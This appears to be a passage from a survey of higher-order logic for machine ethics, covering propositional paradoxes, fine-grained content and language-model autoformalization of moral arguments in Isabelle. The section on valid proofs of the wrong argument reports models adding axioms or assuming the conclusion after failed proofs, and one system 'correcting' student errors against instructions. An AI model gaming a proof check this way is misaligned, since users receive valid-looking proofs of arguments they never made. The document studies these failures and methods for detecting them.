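Now take *f*(*R*), the proposition that Ann ought to make every *R* proposition true, and ask whether it has *R*:

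1. Suppose that *f*(*R*) lacks *R*. Then it lacks the property it mentions, so by definition it has *R*. The supposition contradicts itself.
2. *R*(*f*(*R*)). From 1.
3. *f*(*R*) = *f*(*X*) and ¬*X*(*f*(*R*)), for some *X*. From 2, by the definition of *R*.
4. *X* = *R*. From 3, by the assumption about structure.
5. ¬*R*(*f*(*R*)). From 3 and 4, which contradicts 2.

Only line 4 uses the assumption about structure. Without it, the proof shows that *X* and *R* are different properties, since *f*(*R*) has one and lacks the other, even though *f*(*X*) and *f*(*R*) are the same duty. *Closed Structure* (Fritz, Lederman and Uzquiano 2021) proves this for any *f* that can be written as a formula of HOL, so the result is not specific to obligation. The paper uses a version of HOL that does not assume that equivalent propositions are identical.

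Treating propositions as sets of worlds avoids the contradiction because many rules are then the same proposition. With two worlds there are four propositions and sixteen sets of propositions, so the sixteen rules, one for each set, can express at most four different propositions. For example, the rule that Ann ought to make both "Ann visits" and "Ann telephones" true is the same proposition as the rule that she ought to make "Ann visits and telephones" true.

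The types that block Russell's better-known paradox do not block this one. They prevent us from asking whether a property applies to itself, but *f*(*R*) is a proposition, and the types allow us to ask whether a proposition has a property of propositions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell wrote about the problem to the logician Gottlob Frege, who blamed the notation. John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958 in a logic that Church had designed for meanings, and it is now known as the Russell–Myhill paradox.

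### Structure for written sentences only

The proof does not identify *X*, which suggests a weaker principle that would suit a robot. All the duties in a robot's memory are sentences with no free variables, so perhaps only the propositions that such sentences express need to be structured. Fritz and colleagues show that this principle is consistent in their basic version of HOL. Their models pair sets of worlds with expressions, so two contents can have the same set of worlds and still differ.

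Two results make the retreat less attractive. The principle becomes inconsistent again if the language can also talk about propositions in the plural, as in "these are the things Ann promised". It also conflicts with treating a lambda term applied to an argument as identical to the result, which Isabelle does automatically. With ⊥ as a contradiction and ⊤ as a trivial truth:

1. (λ*p*. *p*) ⊥ = ⊥ = (λ*p*. ⊥) ⊥. Applying each function to ⊥.
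2. λ*p*. *p* = λ*p*. ⊥. From 1, by structure.
3. ⊤ = ⊥. From 2, applying each function to ⊤.

A designer who wanted structured contents in Isabelle would therefore have to keep them separate from Isabelle's own formulas. Fritz and colleagues are more hopeful about attitudes. If even two names for the same woman cannot be swapped after "Oedipus intends", their argument from plurals no longer applies, and a restricted principle about what is equivalent *for a thinker* may be tenable.

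### Ruth's only belief

Arthur Prior published a related paradox in 1961 that arises however coarse or fine the propositions are. Suppose Ruth believes tonight that everything she believes tonight is false. Call this content *L*, so that *L* is ∀*p* (Believes Ruth *p* → ¬*p*):

1. Believes Ruth *L*. Assumption.
2. ¬*L*. If *L* were true, then by 1 it would be one of her beliefs and so false.
3. ∃*p* (Believes Ruth *p* ∧ *p*). From 2: not everything she believes is false.

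*L* is false and the belief in line 3 is true, so Ruth has at least two beliefs. If she had only one belief when she went to bed, it cannot have been *L*. Prior was prepared to accept this, but it is strange for logic to settle a question about Ruth's psychology.

Promises behave in the same way. Suppose Ann makes exactly one promise in her life, which is to break every promise she makes. HOL proves that she has made another one and kept it. A robot with a complete record of Ann's promises would therefore have an inconsistent memory, from which it could prove anything. Tucker observes in *Propositions and Paradoxes* that propositions are also the objects of desire, hope and fear, and that most of the resulting paradoxes have received little attention. A moral agent that represents several attitudes is subject to several of these paradoxes.

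### Limiting the quantifiers

One family of solutions restricts what "every proposition" can cover. In Russell's ramified theory of types, propositions come in orders, and a proposition that quantifies over propositions belongs to a higher order than the ones it covers. So *f*(*R*) is not among the propositions to which *R* might apply, and *L* is not about itself. But the principle that Ann ought to do everything she promised must also be divided by order. If she promised on Monday to visit her mother, and on Tuesday to do whatever she had promised on Monday, the two promises have different orders, and each needs its own principle.

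*Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* instead restricts comprehension, the axiom that every formula determines a property, and proves the resulting logic consistent. A definition may no longer quantify over things of the type it is defining or higher. This excludes *R* and also the definition of common knowledge used for the wise men, which defines one relation between worlds by quantifying over all such relations. The short proof of Boolos's inference would also be unavailable. *The iterative solution to paradoxes for propositions* builds sets, properties and then structured propositions in stages, as mathematicians do with sets, and its theory has limitations comparable to those of set theory.

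Transparent Intensional Logic, begun by Pavel Tichý, is the most developed system of this kind. *Procedural Semantics for Hyperintensional Logic*, by Duží, Jespersen and Materna, sets it out at book length. Its most fine-grained contents are procedures. "15 × 14" and "210" stand for different procedures with the same result, so the nurse can believe that the dose is 15 × 14 without believing that it is 210. The procedures come in orders, much like Russell's propositions, and the promise principle splits in the same way. A group at Ostrava has developed TIL-Script, a programming language based on the logic, for messages between software agents.

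### Finer contents without full structure

The alternative is to keep HOL's quantifiers and give up the idea that different sentences always express different propositions. Richmond Thomason proposed in 1980 that propositions should have a primitive type of their own, here called π. A function "Holds", of type π → *w* → *o*, gives the worlds at which each proposition is true, and two propositions can be true at the same worlds without being identical. The connectives become constants with axioms:

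- Holds (And *p* *q*) *u* ↔ Holds *p* *u* ∧ Holds *q* *u*
- Holds (All *P*) *u* ↔ ∀*x* Holds (*P* *x*) *u*, where *P* has type *i* → π

This is McCarthy's method with types added. The types remove its worst difficulty, handling quantifiers, because a lambda term now supplies *P*. The method still needs axioms for every connective and rules for anything that an agent *should* infer inside its beliefs. Any HOL prover can run such a theory, since it needs only one new type and some axioms. Prior's argument is still valid in it.

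Edward Zalta's object theory also takes propositions as primitive, and adds abstract objects that can serve as the senses of names. Oedipus's idea of Jocasta and his idea of his mother are then different objects, even though both are ideas of the same woman. Daniel Kirchner's embedding of the theory in Isabelle/HOL exposed a contradiction in the version current at the time, and Zalta revised it. HOL's identity rule would treat equivalent propositions as identical, so the embedding makes each proposition depend on a "state" as well as a world. The laws of logic govern only one designated state, so two propositions can agree at every world in that state but differ in other states.

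Impossible worlds achieve the same result more directly. The nurse's beliefs can include worlds where 15 × 14 is 2,100, so she can make her mistake without believing everything. In HOL, a designer would replace the definition of "and" with an axiom that applies only at possible worlds. But belief may then follow no logic at all, because in some impossible world "Ann is asleep and it is raining" is true and "Ann is asleep" is false. Someone has to decide which impossibilities a nurse might overlook, which is much the same task as writing her inference rules.

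A deep embedding gets structure from syntax. Benzmüller declares formulas as a datatype, which Isabelle expands into a large set of axioms, including that formulas built from different parts are different. The Russell–Myhill argument would need a constructor that, like *f*, turned any property of formulas into a formula, and Isabelle rejects datatypes with such a constructor. A rule about everything Ann promised can therefore contain the *word* "promised" but not the property itself. Relating the two requires a truth predicate, with the restrictions that Montague's theorem imposes.

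Truthmaker semantics, which Kit Fine has applied to commands and permissions, is the approach aimed most directly at Ross. In place of whole worlds it uses states, which are parts of worlds, and a state makes a sentence true only if all of it is relevant. A content *q* is part of *p* if two conditions hold:

- Every state that makes *p* true includes one that makes *q* true.
- Every state that makes *q* true is included in one that makes *p* true.

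"Post the letter" is part of "post the letter and lock the door". "Post the letter or burn it" is not part of "post the letter", because posting the letter never includes burning it. If duties extend only to their parts, a robot that ought to do both tasks ought to do each, but a duty to post the letter does not create a duty to post it or burn it. Propositions are now sets of states, so the definitions would fit into HOL as easily as the definitions for worlds. Benjamin Brast-McKie has written a program that searches for countermodels in a semantics of this kind. It is less clear that truthmakers help with the nurse example, because it is hard to say which state makes 15 × 14 equal 210.

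DCEC, FULL and HERA use none of these systems, and LogiKEy uses deep embeddings mainly to check its shallow ones. But DCEC's "intends" is hyperintensional, only because no published rule extends an intention to logically equivalent content. An agent that intends to wake Ann and call the doctor does not automatically intend to call the doctor and wake Ann. SNePS has represented beliefs at this level of detail since the 1980s, but Rapaport built his version to interpret reports of what people believe, and it does not produce moral judgements.

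## Language models that translate moral arguments into logic

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote Gewirth's argument in Isabelle by hand, and Singh did the same for Kant's test. Few ethicists have the training to do this. Large language models can now translate arguments from ordinary English into logical formulas, a process called autoformalization.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, compared logics by having two language models translate the same arguments into each one. Isabelle could check every translation because LogiKEy made the logics available in HOL.

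### From English to Isabelle and back

Each item in the experiment has premises, a conclusion and an explanation, which is a short chain of sentences meant to lead from the premises to the conclusion. The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Translation.** The model turns each sentence into a formula, writes the premises and explanation as Isabelle axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, and sketches a proof.
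2. **Checking.** The pipeline checks the syntax and looks for contradictions among the axioms.
3. **Proof.** Isabelle's automatic provers try to complete the steps of the sketch.
4. **Revision.** If a step fails, the model receives that step and rewrites the explanation in English to fill the gap. The pipeline then starts again, for up to three revisions.

An item counts as a success if Isabelle proves the conclusion from the premises and the latest explanation. The four logics were:

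- **Event-based first-order logic.** Actions are individuals, so "the patient refuses treatment" means that there is an event of refusing, with the patient as its agent. The logic has no rules for "ought". If the argument needs the principle that whatever is obligatory is permissible, someone must add it as an axiom.
- **KD.** This is standard deontic logic, in which that principle follows from axiom D.
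- **System E.** It ranks worlds and has conditional obligations, O(ψ/φ).
- **The Carmo–Jones logic.** It also has conditional obligations, and it separates actual obligations from ideal ones.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

Farjami and colleagues wrote or adapted 103 items. Of these, 47 use reasoning typical of bioethics, in which a general principle supplies a reason for or against an act and the explanation often has to settle a conflict between reasons. Thirteen of the 47 concern euthanasia. The other 56 items test classical logic, common sense, default assumptions and the relations between words such as "must" and "may".

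### A feverish patient refuses treatment

In one of the bioethics items, a patient who is severely confused from a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save her life. Two further premises are that you should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to treat her.

Her refusal would normally be a reason not to treat her, and saving her life is a reason to treat her. But she was not competent when she refused, so her refusal does not express an autonomous decision and does not count against treating her. The reason to treat her remains. Philosophers say that her confusion undercuts the reason not to treat her.

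None of the four logics has an operator for "is a reason for", so GPT-4o had to improvise. Its first proof failed in every logic, and it proposed a different repair in each:

| Logic | "*F* is a reason for *A*" | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | A predicate | The refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless she lacked competence |
| KD | A single letter | If the benefit comes first and the reason not to treat is undercut, you ought to treat |
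| System E | O(*A*/*F*), later a single letter | A refusal that is not autonomous is no valid reason against treatment |
| Carmo–Jones | O(*A*/*F*) | If a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to promote wellbeing by treating takes precedence |

Only the Carmo–Jones version reached a valid explanation. The model translated its repair as a conditional obligation. Let *N* mean that the refusal is not autonomous and *T* that the patient receives the treatment. A proof can then run as follows:

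1. O(*T*/*N*). The repair: given *N*, it ought to be that *T*.
2. *N* is true in every version of the world that is still open. She has already refused, and she was confused when she did.
3. *T* is obligatory in the context of those versions. From 1 and 2, by Narrowing, since treating her is still possible.
4. *T* is an actual obligation. From 3, since the staff could also fail to treat her.

The repairs in first-order logic and system E remove the reason against treatment but do not connect the remaining reason to an obligation. The KD repair makes that connection on the conditions that the benefit comes first and that the reason not to treat is undercut. If the model had also supplied these two conditions, KD would have proved the obligation in one step, so the failure was in the model's translation and not in what KD can express.

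The successful repair comes close to assuming the conclusion. Line 1 already requires the staff to treat anyone whose refusal is not autonomous, and the proof does not use the premise that wellbeing is good. A doctor might object that the patient had refused the same treatment in writing when she was well. The pipeline tests whether a model can find a sentence that makes the argument valid, but not whether the sentence is true. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases.

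### Which logic did best

KD had the highest success rate with both models:

| | First-order | KD | System E | Carmo–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, GPT-4o | 39.81% | 77.67% | 51.46% | 74.76% |
| Success, DeepSeek | 42.72% | 76.70% | 60.19% | 61.17% |
| Syntax errors, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 5.8% |
| Syntax errors, DeepSeek | 3.9% | 7.8% | 16.5% | 19.4% |
| Average revisions, GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
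| Average revisions, DeepSeek | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average time, GPT-4o | 103.7 s | 58.8 s | 65.3 s | 49.8 s |
| Average time, DeepSeek | 109.0 s | 65.3 s | 69.5 s | 60.2 s |

The averages for revisions and time include only successful items, so they cover a different set of problems for each logic. Syntax errors were more common with the two conditional logics. First-order logic had few, so they do not explain why it did badly.

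The totals hide large differences between kinds of item. These are GPT-4o's successes:

| Kind of item | Items | First-order | KD | System E | Carmo–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| "Must", "may" and similar words | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
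| All | 103 | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |

First-order logic worked best on the common-sense items with both models, although ten items are too few to conclude much. Most of first-order logic's deficit comes from bioethics. On the 56 items outside bioethics, GPT-4o succeeded 35 times with either first-order logic or system E.

With GPT-4o, KD leads the Carmo–Jones logic by only three items overall. The lead comes from the questions about "must" and "may", many of which test relations that are axioms or theorems of KD. On the bioethics items, GPT-4o did slightly better with the Carmo–Jones logic.

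A higher success rate does not always mean a better logic. Some items require factual detachment, which infers "it ought to be that ψ" from φ and "given φ, it ought to be that ψ". System E blocks this inference to keep the rules about Peter's data consistent after the company breaks one of them. This lowers its success rate, even though its users may want the inference blocked.

The Carmo–Jones logic may score higher than it should because it can prove too much. Kjos-Hanssen showed that once someone has violated a duty, the original version of this logic makes unrelated acts obligatory. If a model's translation included an unconditional duty and the fact that someone had irreversibly violated it, the desired conclusion could follow whatever the explanation was. The theory would still be consistent, so the pipeline's consistency check would not detect the problem. Trying to prove an absurd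 obligation, such as a duty to kill Mary, from each theory in Isabelle would show whether any of the 39 bioethics successes depend on the flaw.

### Built-in norms without higher-order content

Farjami and colleagues conclude that rules built into a logic work better for ethical arguments than rules added as axioms, and their results support this for the two models they tested. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, identifies translation as the main bottleneck and similarly suggests using deontic logic to keep normative distinctions that first-order logic loses.

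The experiment gives no evidence that moral reasoning needs higher-order content. All four logics ran inside HOL, so the use of HOL did not vary. The deontic logics were also propositional. In KD, for example, the model was instructed to use one letter for a whole action, so "you must stop the car" became O*p*. No item required a belief about a belief, or a quantifier over everything somebody promised.

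The bioethics items contain a quantifier that propositional formulas do not show. "You should respect others' autonomy" is about all people, but in KD it becomes a formula with a single propositional letter. KD cannot apply it to the feverish patient by universal instantiation, so the model has to write a separate conditional that links the principle to her case. Twelve items are mainly about this step from a principle to a reason.

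The comparison with first-order logic also changes two things at once, because the first-order version lacks built-in norms and breaks each sentence into events, agents and objects, which gives the prover longer formulas. A fairer test would include the first-order translation of KD that Furbach and colleagues used for the hospital robots. If that translation did as well as KD, the advantage would come from the norms and not from the modal language.

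### Isabelle code at lower cost

Newer models can write far more Isabelle than these experiments required. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents formalized 39 sections of a standard topology textbook in 24 active days. ChatGPT 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 85,472 lines, with complete proofs of all 806 results. People gave instructions and corrections but wrote none of the code. The work with Claude cost about $160 through a subscription and would have cost about $8,895 at list prices.

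In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) started with an algorithm that had no formal specification. Claude Opus 4.6 produced three Isabelle developments about it, and the researchers wrote no Isabelle themselves. They found the model capable but "not logically infallible". In *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems*, the mathematician Cârstea (2026) used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to formalize a recent paper in under a week for about $50, taking known results from the literature as assumptions.

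By comparison, the embedding of system E and Singh's version of Kant's test are very short, so typing and proving such theories now takes little work. An ethicist could try ten versions of an axiom in the time one used to take.

Definitions remain the weak point. When Bryant and colleagues reviewed the topology by hand, they found the proofs sound but several definitions too weak. One allowed a space whose only point is 0 to have {1} as an open set. The theorems still held because they included the missing conditions as assumptions. Some theorems were also weaker than the textbook versions, and one lemma with a textbook number only restated a definition. According to *AIProver* (2026), experts who reviewed Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem likewise found Claude good at repairing proofs but poor at definitions.

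This matters more in ethics than in topology, because a formal moral theory consists mostly of definitions and axioms, and its proofs are short. The most serious faults in the encodings of Gewirth and Kant were in an axiom and a definition, and Isabelle accepted both. A topologist can compare a definition with the textbook, but there is no agreed definition of a maxim to compare with Singh's.

### Valid proofs of the wrong argument

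A proof assistant such as Isabelle checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas, but it can't check whether the formulas match the English sentences they are supposed to express. If a language model drops the word "not" when translating a patient's refusal, Isabelle will check the resulting proof as usual and won't detect the error.

Isabelle can accept many translations that are not faithful to the English. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) had a model translate everyday arguments from e-SNLI, which also supplied some items in the bioethics dataset. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the translations made with their method, but another model judged only about 63% to be both acceptable to Isabelle and faithful to the English. The 63% figure is rough because the judging model agreed with human annotators on only about 70% of the e-SNLI cases they compared.

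Revision can make a translation worse. Among the e-SNLI problems that people checked by hand, Xu and colleagues found that repeated revision corrected the translation in 16% of cases and spoiled it in 8%. In one case the model added the plausible premise that somebody was human, which was not in the source, and the judge that compared the statements did not flag it.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for a more blatant failure, in which a model changes the problem to make a proof succeed. They found no systematic pattern of this when GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the translation and proof together. But when GPT-5 had to prove a translation it was not supposed to change, it added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, it assumed the conclusion. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed.

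The pipeline for moral arguments also encourages the model to add premises, because it prompts the model for a new explanation whenever a proof fails. Adding a premise is legitimate if a person can see it and decide whether to accept it, but it is a problem if they see only that the argument passed Isabelle's check.

Mistranslations are harder to spot than added axioms. Kim and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in one problem as a design that Max adores, and that a model acting as judge missed the change. A similar error in a hospital case might turn "she did not consent" into "she refused", which would misrepresent a patient who was unconscious.

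Translation can also correct a flawed argument without the user's knowledge. *LeanSide* (2026) reports on a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean, another proof assistant. Experts judged the translations of 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithful, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct steps. The student's mistake often prevented the code from compiling, so the system corrected the mistake despite instructions to preserve it. An ethics committee that used such a tool to test an argument might receive a valid proof of a different argument.

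### Checking the translation

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, distinguish two easily confused standards for a translation. The first is whether the English and the formula mean the same thing in the respects that matter for the task. The second is a test that a computer can run, which only approximates the first.

The simplest way to check a translation is to ask another language model. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tested this on three sets of mathematical statements for which the correct verdicts were known. Of the translations GPT-5.5 accepted, 4.4% to 15.7% were wrong, depending on the set. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 9.2% to 31.0%.

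Mei and Douglas got better results by combining a direct judgement with three further checks:

- **Back-translation.** One model translates the formula into English without seeing the original, and another compares the two versions.
- **Numerical tests.** A program evaluates equations at sample points.
- **Vacuity tests.** A program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

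Together, these reduced the share of wrong translations among those accepted to between 1.9% and 9.2%. But they also flagged between 14.7% and 45.1% of the translations labelled correct, which someone would have to review.

Back-translation suits moral arguments well. For the feverish patient, it would turn O(*T*/*N*) into "if a refusal is not autonomous, the patient ought to receive the treatment", which a doctor can assess without knowing any logic. But it can miss contradictions. Mei and Douglas introduced the vacuity test after a back-translated statement was judged faithful even though its assumptions contradicted each other. A vacuity test could have exposed the problem with Singh's theorem about joking, but it would not have caught the faulty axiom in the encoding of Gewirth. To catch that kind of error, a designer needs test cases with known verdicts, the closest equivalent in ethics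 to numerical tests.

Cârstea also settled the translation of the main theorem before starting on the proof, so that the model could not change the statement to make it easier to prove. He had the model spend 24 hours trying to derive a contradiction from the translated assumptions. It found none, but the translations needed one revision because the original paper had been imprecise about a technical term.

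*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) matches individual phrases in the original text to parts of the formula and judges each match under stated assumptions. This helps show where a translation went wrong, which a single verdict on the whole translation does not. The benchmark contains 4,982 of these matches, all for mathematics. A moral version could record whether "should" in a given sentence expresses a strict duty or only a reason that other reasons might outweigh.

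Legal rules give the best idea so far of how language models translate norms into logic. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one agent draft formal versions of data-protection rules and four others check them, before people reviewed the results. The models did well on rules with explicit triggers but badly on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to act. They also confused the procedure for exercising a right with the conditions for having it.

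Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to choices about what to represent, not to errors of logic. A ward robot could make the same mistake with a rule that patients may refuse treatment by signing a form. If the model translates the signature as a condition of the right, it follows that a patient too weak to sign has no right to refuse, and a prover will confirm that inference.
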